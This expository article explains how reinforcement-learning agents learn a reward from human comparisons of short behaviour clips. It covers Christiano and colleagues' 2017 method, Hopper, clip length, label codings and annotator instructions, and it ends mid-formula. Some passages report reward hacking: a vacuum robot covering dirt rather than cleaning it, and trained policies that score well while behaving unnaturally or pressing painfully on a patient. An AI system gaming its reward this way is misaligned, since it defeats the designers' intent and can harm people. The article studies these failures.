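# Learning a Reward Function from Human Comparisons of Short Behaviour Clips

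## Training an agent when no reward function is available

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, called the reward. Normally a programmer writes the rule that computes the score, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it. One alternative is to learn the rule from a person who watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, adapted this method to deep learning, and researchers still use it in 2026. The method raises the question of when a person's comparisons can replace a reward that nobody can write down.

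### The parts of a reinforcement-learning problem

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is a common test case. It is two-dimensional, with three hinges connecting its torso, thigh, leg and foot. According to *Hopper*, a documentation page from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the software, the agent receives an observation of eleven numbers at each time step: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three hinges, and six velocities. The agent responds with an action, three numbers between −1 and 1 that set the turning force (torque) at each hinge. The simulator then advances time by 0.008 seconds and the cycle repeats, for up to 1,000 steps, or eight seconds. The whole sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory.

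A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work it is usually a neural network, a function with a large number of adjustable values called parameters. For Hopper, the network takes in eleven numbers and outputs three, and changing the parameters changes the outputs. Training means adjusting the parameters in small steps to improve some measured quantity. A neural network can approximate almost any function from numbers to numbers, so a second network can serve as the reward function.

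The reward function r takes the observation and action at each step and returns one number. Hopper's standard reward gives 1 point for every step on which the robot is still upright, adds its forward speed, and subtracts a small charge for large torques. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, which is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, with later rewards usually counting for less:

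G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues set it to 0.995 for their simulated robots, so a reward 200 steps away counted for about 37% of an immediate one. With γ at 0, the agent would maximize only its next reward, while a value near 1 makes it worthwhile to crouch now in order to jump later. Because the policy or the environment can be random, the agent's goal is to maximize the expected return. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every starting state.

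The agent learns about its task only through the reward function r, so the same algorithm with a different r produces different behaviour. With the standard reward, Hopper learns to hop to the right. The standard set-up can't be used to train backflips, because by default it ends the run once the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees.

### Writing the reward by hand

Researchers at OpenAI spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints the code. With the variable names translated, the reward at each step is

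backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

where joint effort is the torque at each hinge times the speed of that hinge, summed over the three. A Hopper at its starting height of 1.25 metres that spins backward at 5 radians per second, with the last two terms at zero, earns 5 × 1.375, or about 6.9, for that step. Nothing in the formula mentions a complete turn or a landing on the foot. Whoever wrote it had to guess that a robot with a reward for spinning, and a somewhat larger one for spinning high up, would end up doing flips.

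Two hours of work produced a hand-written reward function that trained the robot to do a backflip. OpenAI judged the result much less elegant than the flip the robot learned from about 900 human comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. The backflip is still a slightly awkward example for Christiano and colleagues, who write that it is unclear how to hand-engineer a reward for such behaviours. It is better evidence for a weaker claim, that a person can judge a flip on sight well before anyone can describe it in terms of joint velocities.

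A reward function for a backflip has to settle details that the goal leaves open, such as whether to reward or penalise travelling backward. *Text2Reward* (2023) presents a system in which a language model writes the reward code. Its backflip function for Hopper rewards rotation at the foot joint in either direction, deducts 100 when the torso sinks below a set height, and multiplies the penalty for travelling backward by ten. OpenAI's function for the same flip gives a small bonus for travelling backward.

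For other tasks, nobody has a formula even this good. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Any reward for these would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, such as camera pixels and joint angles. A person can easily see that a table is clean, but it is very hard to specify which pixel values show this for every table and in every light. One can still imagine a true reward function that scores each step just as the person wants, but the programmer doesn't have it and uses a rough substitute.

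Rough substitutes for a reward function go wrong because the agent maximises exactly what they specify. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded according to how little dirt its camera can see. The robot may earn the full reward by covering the dirt instead of cleaning it. This is usually called reward hacking. The survey also lists difficulties that arise even when the agent does not exploit the reward in this way. A reward often has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and these two purposes conflict. Where several aims compete, the designer has to specify a trade-off between them that nobody may know.

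Some outcomes seem to call for an infinite penalty, but standard algorithms can't handle one, so the designer picks a finite number instead. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) cites a medical-treatment problem in which the patient's death carries a reward of −60. Ignoring discounting, a policy under that reward would accept an extra one-in-sixty risk of death for any gain of more than 1 point elsewhere, a trade-off that probably no one intended.

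In practice, designers write a reward function and adjust it until the agent's behaviour looks right. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on correspondence with researchers who had trained driving agents. All eight groups that described their process had written a weighted sum of features, then revised the weights or features by trial and error until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. A person was therefore already judging behaviour in each project, but those judgements affected the agent only through guesses about which weights or features to change.

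Language models can now do much of the guesswork in writing a reward function. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), their reward code typically scores far higher on benchmarks than code written by people. But a benchmark's own reward can be a poor substitute for the intended behaviour. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies reached at least three quarters of the reference reward, and the only two raters, both co-authors of the study, found all 9 unnatural. In another suite, a robot earned a good score for scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Stronger evidence, which doesn't depend on raters, comes from two policies that the researchers scripted by hand. One hops along facing backward and the other rocks in place, yet they earned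 about as much reference reward as the trained policies.

Describing the goal to the language model in more detail does not reliably help either. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested this on simulated pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway driving. They measured how close a reward function was to the true reward by how similarly the two ranked 500 trajectories. Even an extremely detailed description of the true reward often yielded a function no closer to it than no description at all. Reward functions fitted to preferences were closer. These preferences came from either a program that consulted the true reward or a language model, so the experiments tested preferences as a format for conveying a goal but did not test how well people supply them.

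### Demonstrations and step-by-step feedback

A person who cannot write a reward function may still be able to demonstrate the task. In imitation learning, the agent copies the demonstration directly. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be best, and the agent then trains on that reward. Both methods require somebody who can produce examples of good behaviour.

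Demonstrating a behaviour for Hopper would mean choosing three torques 125 times a second, for a body with one leg and no human counterpart. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) considers swarms of robots, where the target behaviour belongs to the swarm as a whole. An expert can hardly demonstrate that behaviour or work out what reward each robot should get, but can often still tell which of two attempts was better. Demonstrations can still be useful where they exist, but not for behaviour that a person can recognise without being able to perform it.

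The remaining option is for a person to watch the agent and reward it directly at each step, but there is too much behaviour to watch. The backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience, and Christiano and colleagues say that deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours. Some earlier systems learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, which rules out training on this scale. TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, fit a reward function to a trainer's feedback, but in much simpler settings where the agent could learn the desired policy fairly quickly. By contrast, 900 comparisons between clips of a second and a half add up to 45 minutes of footage. People also gave comparisons more consistently than numerical scores.

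Christiano and colleagues set four requirements for a solution:

1. It should work for tasks where a person can only recognise the desired behaviour, without necessarily being able to demonstrate it.
2. Non-experts should be able to teach the agent.
3. It should scale to large problems.
4. It should be economical with the person's feedback.

Agents can't learn from demonstrations when people can recognise the desired behaviour but can't perform it. Non-experts can't usually write a reward function by hand, and rewarding every step takes too much of a person's time. Existing work on learning from preferences had not scaled to large problems.

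### Learning from preferences before 2017

Fürnkranz and colleagues observed that expert feedback is often qualitative. Chess commentators call a move good or a blunder without saying how many points it gained or lost. In football, a corner kick is clearly worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but nobody can say by how much. The group therefore proposed a form of reinforcement learning that learns from preferences between trajectories and needs no numbers from the expert.

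Numerical rewards put all trajectories in a single order, because any two totals can be compared. Preferences may leave some trajectories unranked. For example, an expert may decline to rank two therapies if each does better on a different criterion. Without totals there is also no expected return, so Fürnkranz and colleagues needed another way to compare policies. Roughly, one policy is better than another if, for every possible trajectory, it is at least as likely to produce something as good or better.

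The 2017 method is less general because it assumes that the person's answers reflect a numerical reward. Researchers still argue about this assumption. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the idea that every goal amounts to maximising reward as one of the field's unexamined beliefs.

Akrour and co-workers had meanwhile built a working training loop, first in 2011 and then with better-chosen queries in *APRIL*. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks the demonstration against the best one so far, and the robot updates its model of the expert's preferences and looks for a better policy. The model groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, describes a trajectory by the share of time the robot spends in each, and learns a weight for every cluster. Akrour and co-workers reported that a couple of dozen rankings were enough on two small simulated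 problems, a car climbing out of a valley and a course of cancer treatment. However, the expert had to assess an entire trajectory for each ranking.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) introduced short runs in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Their expert compares two runs that begin in the same state. The runs were ten steps long in most tests and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, in a bicycle simulation. The method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the run closer to what that policy would have done. It also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state. The expert in the experiments was a program with a hand-designed target policy, so Wilson and colleagues showed that the inference works when the answers fit the model, but not whether it works with people.

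Christiano and colleagues (2017) took their basic approach from Akrour's group and their style of query from Wilson's, and they describe their own contribution as scaling the method up. Akrour's group had used hand-coded features on small discrete problems and on continuous ones with four degrees of freedom. Christiano's group used a neural network instead, and tested it on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on Atari games. The two clips in a comparison no longer had to start from the same state. Most of the human answers came from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. The experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's but less than ten times as much human time, because each clip lasted only one or two seconds.

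*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's own account of the work, describes the system as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it.

The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total output of a second neural network, the reward model. Periodically, the system takes two clips from the agent's recent trajectories, and a human annotator chooses the better one. A separate process keeps refitting the reward model to all the answers collected so far, so the reward model and the policy are trained at the same time.

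## The clip: a short sequence of observations and actions

An annotator never judges the agent's whole career, only short excerpts from it. Each excerpt, or clip, is a stretch of consecutive steps from one trajectory. Christiano and colleagues, who use the term trajectory segment, write it as

σ = ((o₀, a₀), (o₁, a₁), …, (oₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁))

The Greek letter σ (sigma) stands for the clip, which is k steps long. The observation o₀ is what the agent received at the clip's first step, and a₀ is the action it took in response. Steps are numbered from 0 wherever in the trajectory the clip begins, so the last step is number k − 1. If O is the set of all possible observations and A the set of all possible actions, then σ belongs to (O × A)ᵏ, meaning it consists of k observation-action pairs, one for each step. For Hopper, each pair holds 14 numbers, 11 for the observation and 3 for the action, so a three-step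 clip is a list of 42 numbers covering 0.024 seconds.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, used a task that is easier to write out. A delivery van drives around a grid of ten by ten cells, one cell per step, and the agent observes only the van's position. Suppose the van starts in column 2, row 5, drives right twice and then goes up. The clip is

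σ = (((2, 5), right), ((3, 5), right), ((4, 5), up))

There are no rewards in this list, because the true reward is what the learner is trying to find out.

The list also omits the cell where the van ends up, column 4, row 6. Knox and colleagues include the final position in their clips, which consist of transitions, each with a starting point, an action and the point it led to. A clip of three transitions therefore contains three actions and four positions. Their reward function also takes the next position as an input, while that of Christiano's group takes only the current observation and action. This difference hardly matters on the delivery grid, where "up" always has the same result, but it does matter when results are random. If a gamble wins in one clip and loses in another, and both clips stop right after the bet, the two lists of observations and actions can be identical.

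### States, observations and other notations

Knox and colleagues write s for state where Christiano and colleagues write o for observation. A state is a complete description of the environment, which determines the probabilities of everything that can happen next. An observation is what the agent receives, which may contain less information. For example, a single frame of the Atari game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the same frame can appear just before the agent wins or loses a point.

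For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues used a standard remedy, giving the reward model the last four frames as input at each step. Each frame is 84 by 84 pixels, so the input is 28,224 numbers covering about a fifth of a second. Where four frames are too few, they suggest a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier steps so the reward can depend on everything the agent has observed so far.

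Other papers use different terms and notation for a clip. Wilson and colleagues call it a K-length trajectory. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls it a trajectory fragment. *PAWS* (2026), a training method, uses k for the step at which the clip starts and N for its length.

| Source | Term | Symbol and length | Observations or states | Actions |
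|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | trajectory segment | σ, length k | k observations | k |
| *PAWS* | trajectory segment | τ, length N | N states | N |
| Wilson and colleagues | trajectory | ξ, length K | K + 1 states | K |
| Knox and colleagues | segment | σ, length ∣σ∣ | ∣σ∣ + 1 states | ∣σ∣ |
| Skalse and colleagues | trajectory fragment | ζ, length n | n + 1 states | n |

### Why both clips have the same length

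Knox and colleagues assume that the two clips in a pair are equally long, and Christiano's group likewise gives both clips k steps. The usual preference model scores a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards over its steps, so a longer clip has more terms in its sum. Hopper gives 1 point for each step the robot is upright, so the same behaviour, standing still, would earn 60 points in a 60-step clip and 40 in a 40-step clip.

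When clips differ in length, a reward model can also learn to predict people's judgements from length alone. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a study in which eight people rated clips one at a time instead of comparing them. The Hopper clips lasted up to 200 steps but ended early if the robot fell, so short clips mostly showed failures and long ones successes. A reward model could match many of these ratings by giving every step the same positive reward, without learning anything about hopping.

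Some tasks can end before a clip reaches its full length. The delivery run, for example, is over when the van reaches its destination or hits a sheep. Knox and colleagues then pad the clip with dummy steps in an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and where every reward is 0. The clip still has a formal length of three but may contain only one or two real moves. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also used a delivery task with three-move clips, and in one set of 500 pairs, 72 had one clip that ended early.

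Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings, though they did so for a different reason. Their simulated robots keep going after a fall and receive a penalty instead, and their Atari agents get no signal when they lose a life or the game ends. If a run stopped whenever the robot fell, the stopping would give the agent information about the task, and the researchers wanted it to depend on human feedback alone.

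Skalse and colleagues drop the equal-length rule. In their theory, an annotator can compare fragments of any length, even a single transition with an empty fragment. An empty fragment has a total reward of 0, so an annotator who reliably prefers the transition reveals that its reward is positive. A real annotator couldn't watch an empty clip, but the set-up is an idealisation for working out the most that comparisons could reveal. They leave the effect of minimum and maximum lengths to future work.

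### Where the clips start

The advantage of starting both clips from the same state, as in Wilson's work, is that any difference between them comes from the agent's behaviour or from chance. This requires a simulator that can start from any state, and somebody has to decide which starting states are sensible. Wilson and colleagues suggest, for example, leaving out states in which the bicycle has already crashed.

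Suitable starting states are harder to find for more complicated bodies. Christiano and colleagues point out that a randomly chosen state is usually one the robot could never reach, and that good behaviour covers only a small part of the possible states. For example, setting a Hopper's eleven state values at random could put its torso sideways in mid-air with its joints spinning in opposite directions. They therefore take clips from the agent's own trajectories and let each one start in whatever state the agent was in at that point.

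Clips that begin in different situations are harder for the annotator to compare. One robot may begin its clip in mid-hop and the other flat on the ground, and the one in mid-hop looks better whether or not it acts better. Christiano's group told their contractors not to worry about how the agent got into its situation. They were to give an Atari player no credit for having more lives or being on a more advanced level, and to treat a clip as average play if the player was already dead when it began. These rules are sensible, but following them means ignoring something in plain view, and clips from different stages of a task still cause errors. Christiano and colleagues showed that training worked despite these problems.

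Clips are still sometimes compared from the same starting state when the environment is easy to reset. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* did this in some of its grid experiments. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) note in *SP3O* that this is impossible in other environments, which is why their method accepts clips that start anywhere.

### What the annotator sees and what the network receives

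The annotator watches a video. For the simulated robots, the reward model instead receives the clip's observations and actions as numbers, which do not exactly match what the video shows.

Torque is the clearest mismatch between what annotators see and what the clip contains. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques from their robot tasks because torques aren't visible on screen, so a reward that includes the penalty poorly represents what a person watching the video would prefer. The torques are still in the clip, as the actions a₀, a₁ and so on. A reward model can therefore attach a value to large torques, which no annotator judged, if they correlate with something the annotators did judge.

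The video can also show things that the observations leave out. The contractors' first criterion for Hopper was how far the middle of the robot moved to the right, but the eleven numbers in the observation don't include its horizontal position. This does no harm because they include its forward speed, which adds up over the steps to the distance covered. If people cared about something the observations did not reflect, such as the colour of the floor, the network could not predict their choices, however many comparisons it was trained on.

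The Atari games display the score on screen. A reward model could learn to read it, and then the experiment would not test whether the model could learn a goal from the play itself. So Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games. They also blanked out the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro.

### How long a clip should be

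Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips for the robots, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and 25-step clips, or 1.7 seconds, for Atari. Step counts from different studies are hard to compare without knowing how long a step lasts. For example, at the 0.008 seconds per step in Hopper's current documentation, a 1.5-second clip would be nearly 190 steps.

Christiano and colleagues chose these lengths based on how long people took to answer. With very short clips, raters needed time just to understand the situation, so shortening a clip further saved little time. With longer clips, the answering time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers tried to pick the shortest clip for which the time was already proportional, and the contractors then took three to five seconds to compare an average pair.

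Longer recordings take far more time to label. In a study of labelling software, *FARPLS* (2024), participants compared 115 pairs of trajectories in which a robot arm picks something up and puts it down. A session took 90 to 120 minutes, or 47 to 63 seconds per pair, including instructions and loading times. *RoboGaze* (2026) reports that the time needed for a harder job, marking the exact start and end of events in robot videos, grew nearly in proportion to clip length. A minute-long clip took five to six times as long as a ten-second one.

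Christiano and colleagues tried comparing single steps instead of clips on the robot tasks. Performance was much worse, and they estimate that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. Single steps did worse because one answer about two of them contains less information than one answer about two whole clips. Human difficulty in judging a still picture can't explain the result, because a synthetic annotator, which consults the known reward, supplied the 700 answers in each run.

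A clip also gives human annotators context that a single frame lacks. Christiano and colleagues often found longer Atari clips easier to compare, and they suspect that human feedback failed to get the agent past the first level of Qbert because the short clips were confusing. Longer clips also produce fewer ties. In a game where points are rare, two short clips will often both contain none, which gives a synthetic annotator no basis for preferring either. Longer clips don't always prevent ties, however. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) used 200-step clips of a dot navigating a maze, and reward was still so rare that most pairs would have been ties even under a narrow definition.

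A preference for a long clip doesn't show which steps made it better. The network has to work that out from many comparisons, which is called the credit-assignment problem. Knox and colleagues expected a trade-off, since a longer clip covers more behaviour but makes each answer harder to use. They tested this on 30 small delivery grids. A program compared clips of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 or 20 random moves, in sets of between 3 and 3,000 comparisons, and the researchers counted how often the learned reward led to near-optimal driving.

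Longer clips clearly helped when the program judged clips by partial return and made no mistakes. The rank correlation between clip length and success averaged 0.80, where 1 would mean that success rose with every increase in length and 0 that there was no relationship. With random mistakes in the answers, it was 0.51. When the program judged clips by regret, or how far the moves fell short of the best available ones, longer clips helped only slightly with mistakes in the answers and did not detectably help without them. The expected downside of longer clips did not appear at lengths of up to 20.

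Later results are similar but weaker. *LEMUR* (2026) tried clips of 1, 35 and 50 steps with 300 comparisons from each annotator. The method still worked with the shorter clips but did somewhat better with longer ones, and clip length made more difference than choosing the most informative pairs. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* found that 25-step clips worked about as well as 200-step clips on most tasks with a simulated two-legged walker, contrary to what the researchers had expected. They suggest that walking is so repetitive that a short clip shows everything relevant. Results might well differ for a task with distinct stages.

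Knox's tests and *LEMUR* fix the number of comparisons, which favours long clips, because 300 comparisons between 20-step clips show the annotator twenty times as much behaviour as 300 comparisons between single steps. Christiano and colleagues found that, with human annotators, longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. They give no figures, but they are right to separate the two measures, because for clips longer than a second or two, the time an annotator needs depends on the number of frames.

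Assmus and colleagues ask which length is best for a fixed amount of viewing. Their method, SP3O, trains the agent without a reward model, but the argument about clip length does not depend on much of that. They assume that the annotator judges a clip by the rewards in it plus a guess at how well the agent will do afterwards, and that this guess may be wrong by up to ν. The annotator watches N steps in total, in clips of L steps, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of the agent's policy is at most

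(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L × ln(2/δ) / N) + γᴸ⁻¹ × ν

where γ is the discount rate. The term with the square root grows with L. If the total viewing is fixed, longer clips mean fewer clips, and an average over fewer clips is less reliable. The other term shrinks with L, because the guess concerns what happens after the clip, and the further away that is, the more it is discounted. With L = 1 the guess counts in full. The annotator would have to know at a glance how good a single action is for everything that follows.

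As a made-up example of how the terms balance, let γ = 0.9, ν = 5 and δ = 0.05, and suppose the annotator watches 10,000 steps. The bound is 5.2 for single steps and 3.7 for clips of 5 steps. It is lowest, at about 1.3, for clips of 34 steps, and rises to 1.9 for clips of 100 steps. If the annotator watches only 1,000 steps, the length that minimizes the bound falls to about 21 steps. Because the formula gives only an upper limit on the error, it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for any particular length.

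Assmus and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They tried clips of 5 to 40 steps under six viewing budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged the results over 4,000 runs. The best length rose steadily with the budget, as the formula predicts. However, a program answered the comparisons, using the reward the agent actually went on to collect instead of a guess about the future. The budget also counts every step equally, but people need a moment to understand any clip, so very short clips are less efficient for them than the formula implies.

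*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares complete trajectories instead of clips, using simulated annotators. One reason to do this is that a clip usually ends before the consequences of the behaviour have played out. People seem to take those consequences into account, whereas a program that adds up the rewards inside the clip does not. A complete trajectory leaves no later consequences to anticipate. The paper accepts that this makes credit assignment harder. Human annotators would also need more time to watch complete trajectories, and *PAWS* adds that people's preferences over long trajectories are hard to obtain reliably.

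Researchers choose a clip length that people can judge and the algorithm can still learn from. In the Hopper rating study, researchers found 50 steps too short to assess the robot's behaviour and expected much longer clips to make learning harder, so they set the limit at 200. At 0.008 seconds per step, that is 1.6 seconds, almost exactly the length Christiano's group had chosen nine years earlier. Two sets of human comparisons now in use for robot-manipulation tasks have clips of 25 and 100 steps.

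### Clips of text

For language models, the clip is usually a whole answer, and the annotator compares two answers to the same prompt. A common starting state is hard to arrange for a robot but easy here, because the model can respond to the same prompt repeatedly. The model decides where to stop, so the answers can differ in length. Knox and colleagues class the best-known systems of this kind as having a clip length of 1, because the whole answer counts as a single action with a single reward. A long answer therefore has no more terms in its sum than a short one. Assmus and colleagues compared this arrangement with shorter clips of text. At each training step, the language model GPT-J wrote two continuations of up to 64 tokens (words or parts of words) for each of eight prompts, and a program that measures toxicity judged them. Two existing methods learned from comparing the two continuations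 of each prompt. A third, SP3O, split the continuations into sentences and compared randomly paired sentences, which kept the amount of text to judge about the same. With 64 tokens, SP3O did about as well as the better of the other two methods. When the limit rose to 128 and then 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity faster than before, and the other two reduced it more slowly. But a program can detect toxicity one sentence at a time, while whether an answer is correct or complete often depends on all of it.

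## The comparison: what the annotator is asked and how the answer is recorded

In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a contractor opened a web page and saw two clips side by side. One might show a Hopper falling over, and the other might show it hopping to the right. The contractor answered with the arrow keys, pressing left or right to pick the better clip, up for a tie, and down for "can't tell". Contractors judged several hundred to several thousand pairs for each task.

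The program stores each answer as a triple (σ¹, σ², μ), where σ¹ and σ² are the two clips. μ (mu) is a pair of numbers that add up to 1 and show how the preference is divided between the clips. Picking the left clip gives μ = (1, 0), picking the right clip gives (0, 1), and a tie gives (0.5, 0.5). If the annotator answers "can't tell", the program stores nothing.

A tie and a "can't tell" have different effects on training. A tie is recorded as μ = (0.5, 0.5), which pushes the reward model to give the two clips the same total reward. In the Pendulum task, where the pendulum should point upwards, the instructions warned of many ties between fallen pendulums. Each of those ties is evidence that one fallen pendulum is as bad as another. Christiano and colleagues found ties informative as long as they were not too common. But a contractor who presses "tie" out of confusion records an equality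 that may be false. The instructions therefore reserved "can't tell" for clips that were hard to understand or evaluate, such as a pendulum off the side of the screen. Discarding these pairs keeps false equalities out of the data, but it leaves the reward model with no guidance on the situations people find hardest to judge.

### Other codings of the same answer

Many later papers replace the pair of numbers with a single number y, equal to the first entry of μ. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) restates the 2017 labels this way, as 1, 0 and 0.5. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) keeps the pairs and also excludes clips that can't be compared. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *VLM-AR3L* (2026) use −1 to mark "no preference".

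| Answer | Christiano and colleagues, Ni and colleagues | Cao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | *VLM-AR3L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clip better | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second clip better | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Can't compare | not stored | no code | no code | −1 |

The codings are interchangeable for a clear preference, provided everyone knows which clip each number stands for. This is easy to get wrong. Cao and colleagues define 1 as a preference for the left clip in one passage and 0 as a complete preference for the first clip in another. A program that reversed the labels would learn to reward the worse clip in every pair.

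The training formula in *PrefO2O* has terms only for labels 1 and 0, so a tied pair, marked −1, contributes nothing. *VLM-AR3L* gives ties and incomparable pairs the same marker, so they can't be told apart afterwards.

### What the instructions asked for

The contractors' main instruction was to choose the clip in which "better things happen", judging only what they saw in it. The Atari instructions also told them to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and asked them to play the game for five minutes before starting. These rules bring the answers closer to the usual preference model's assumption that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher partial return.

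The phrase "better things happen" focuses the contractor on events rather than the agent's skill. An expert player can spend a 1.7-second clip waiting, while a clumsy player hits an enemy ship by luck in another. The contractor should choose the clip with the lucky hit because it has the higher sum of rewards. Someone asked which player was better might choose the expert's clip, and the rewards in the two clips could not explain that choice.

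The rule about judging only what is visible matters because a partial return includes no reward for anything after the clip's last step. Suppose a contractor marks down a Hopper that is leaning and will probably fall just after the clip ends. The reward model can fit that answer only by assigning the penalty for the fall to the lean. An agent might still learn well from such a reward, but the reward would reflect the expected fall instead of scoring the step itself.

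Ignoring how the agent reached its situation also keeps events before the clip from affecting the comparison. Otherwise the reward model could learn to reward the agent at every step simply for being on an advanced level.

The guides to individual tasks include more detailed rules, some of which affect the shape of the reward function. In Reacher, a robot arm should keep its tip close to a target. Under the guide, being near for part of the clip and far for the rest is worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. For example, one arm might spend half the clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2, while another stays at distance 1. If the reward is minus the distance, both average −1. If it is minus the square of the distance, the first averages −2 and the second −1, which matches the guide's ranking. So a reward model that fits these answers has to penalise large distances more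 than proportionally.

Hopper's guide is harder to reconcile with a sum of rewards. It ranks robots by how far they move to the right, and uses height only when two are roughly tied. In a made-up example, the robot moves 100, 92 and 84 centimetres in three clips, is higher in the clips where it moves less, and distances within 10 centimetres count as a rough tie. The 92-centimetre clip beats the 100-centimetre clip on height, and the 84-centimetre clip beats the 92-centimetre clip the same way. But the 100-centimetre clip beats the 84-centimetre clip on distance. Total rewards can't produce this cycle, so a contractor who followed the guide perfectly could still give answers that no reward function fits. This probably does little harm in practice, because it happens only when the distances are close.

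The guides also limit what the benchmark experiments can show about goals that nobody can put into words, because the researchers had already described each goal to the contractors in a sentence or two. The backflip is a better test of such goals because the researchers answered those comparisons themselves, by their own idea of a good flip.

### Why ask for comparisons and not scores?

The answers were cheap to collect because annotators took only three to five seconds per pair. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours, or $36 of work at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari run. But a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, as Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*. A numerical score for each clip could carry much more.

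Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, especially on the robot tasks and on new behaviours such as the backflip. They report this from experience and give no figures. One possible reason is that scores depend on what other clips the annotator has seen. A single hop may look like 8 out of 10 early in training, when nearly every Hopper clip shows a fall, but like a 3 later. A comparison needs no such scale, so the annotator should prefer the same clip of a given pair at either time.

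Comparisons also had an advantage when human inconsistency played no part. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues gave the learner the true total reward of each clip and trained the reward model to predict it by minimising the squared error. On the simulated robots, training on comparisons worked much better. This is surprising at first, because the totals contain all the information in the comparisons and more.

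The researchers think the likely reason is that rewards vary greatly in size, which makes the totals hard to predict. Suppose three clips have true totals of 2, 4 and 300. Predicting 270 for the last one gives a squared error of 900, while swapping the predictions for the other two gives a combined error of only 8. Training then concentrates on the large total, even if the clip with a total of 2 shows a fall and the clip with a total of 4 shows a first step. When the model is trained to predict comparisons instead, putting those two clips in the wrong order is a substantial error by itself.

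On Atari, comparisons and totals gave significantly different results, but neither was consistently better. The researchers had clipped the Atari rewards, which removed the problem of scale because the reward model effectively only had to predict whether a reward was positive, negative or zero. They could not do the same for the robots, where the relative sizes of the rewards matter. They tested only one way of fitting totals, and a better way of rescaling them might narrow the gap. The experiment is good evidence that precise numbers can be harder to learn from than comparisons, but it can't show how well people's own scores would have worked.

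### Asking how much better, or why

A middle course is to keep the comparison but also ask how strong the preference is. The format already allows this, since μ can be (0.8, 0.2) as well as (1, 0). Cao and colleagues let the label take any value from 0 to 1 and tested this on five simulated robots. With 1,400 labels, the final reward in Walker was about 1,000 points higher than with ordinary labels, and in Swimmer it was about 350 instead of 300. Hopper showed little difference.

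These gains are weak evidence about graded human answers. A program produced the labels from the true reward. It identified which clip earned more and set the label by how good that clip was compared with all the others, ignoring the gap between the two. Two excellent clips that are almost equal therefore receive a label close to 1 or 0, the strongest possible preference. The labels also give the learner extra information about the true reward, which may be enough to explain the improvement.

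Wilde and colleagues tested graded answers with people. Their participants watched a robot arm serve a drink in two different ways and moved a slider towards the one they preferred. If P and Q are the two trajectories, an ordinary choice of P reveals only that r(P) is at least as high as r(Q). An ideal slider answer reveals

r(P) − r(Q) = ψ × β

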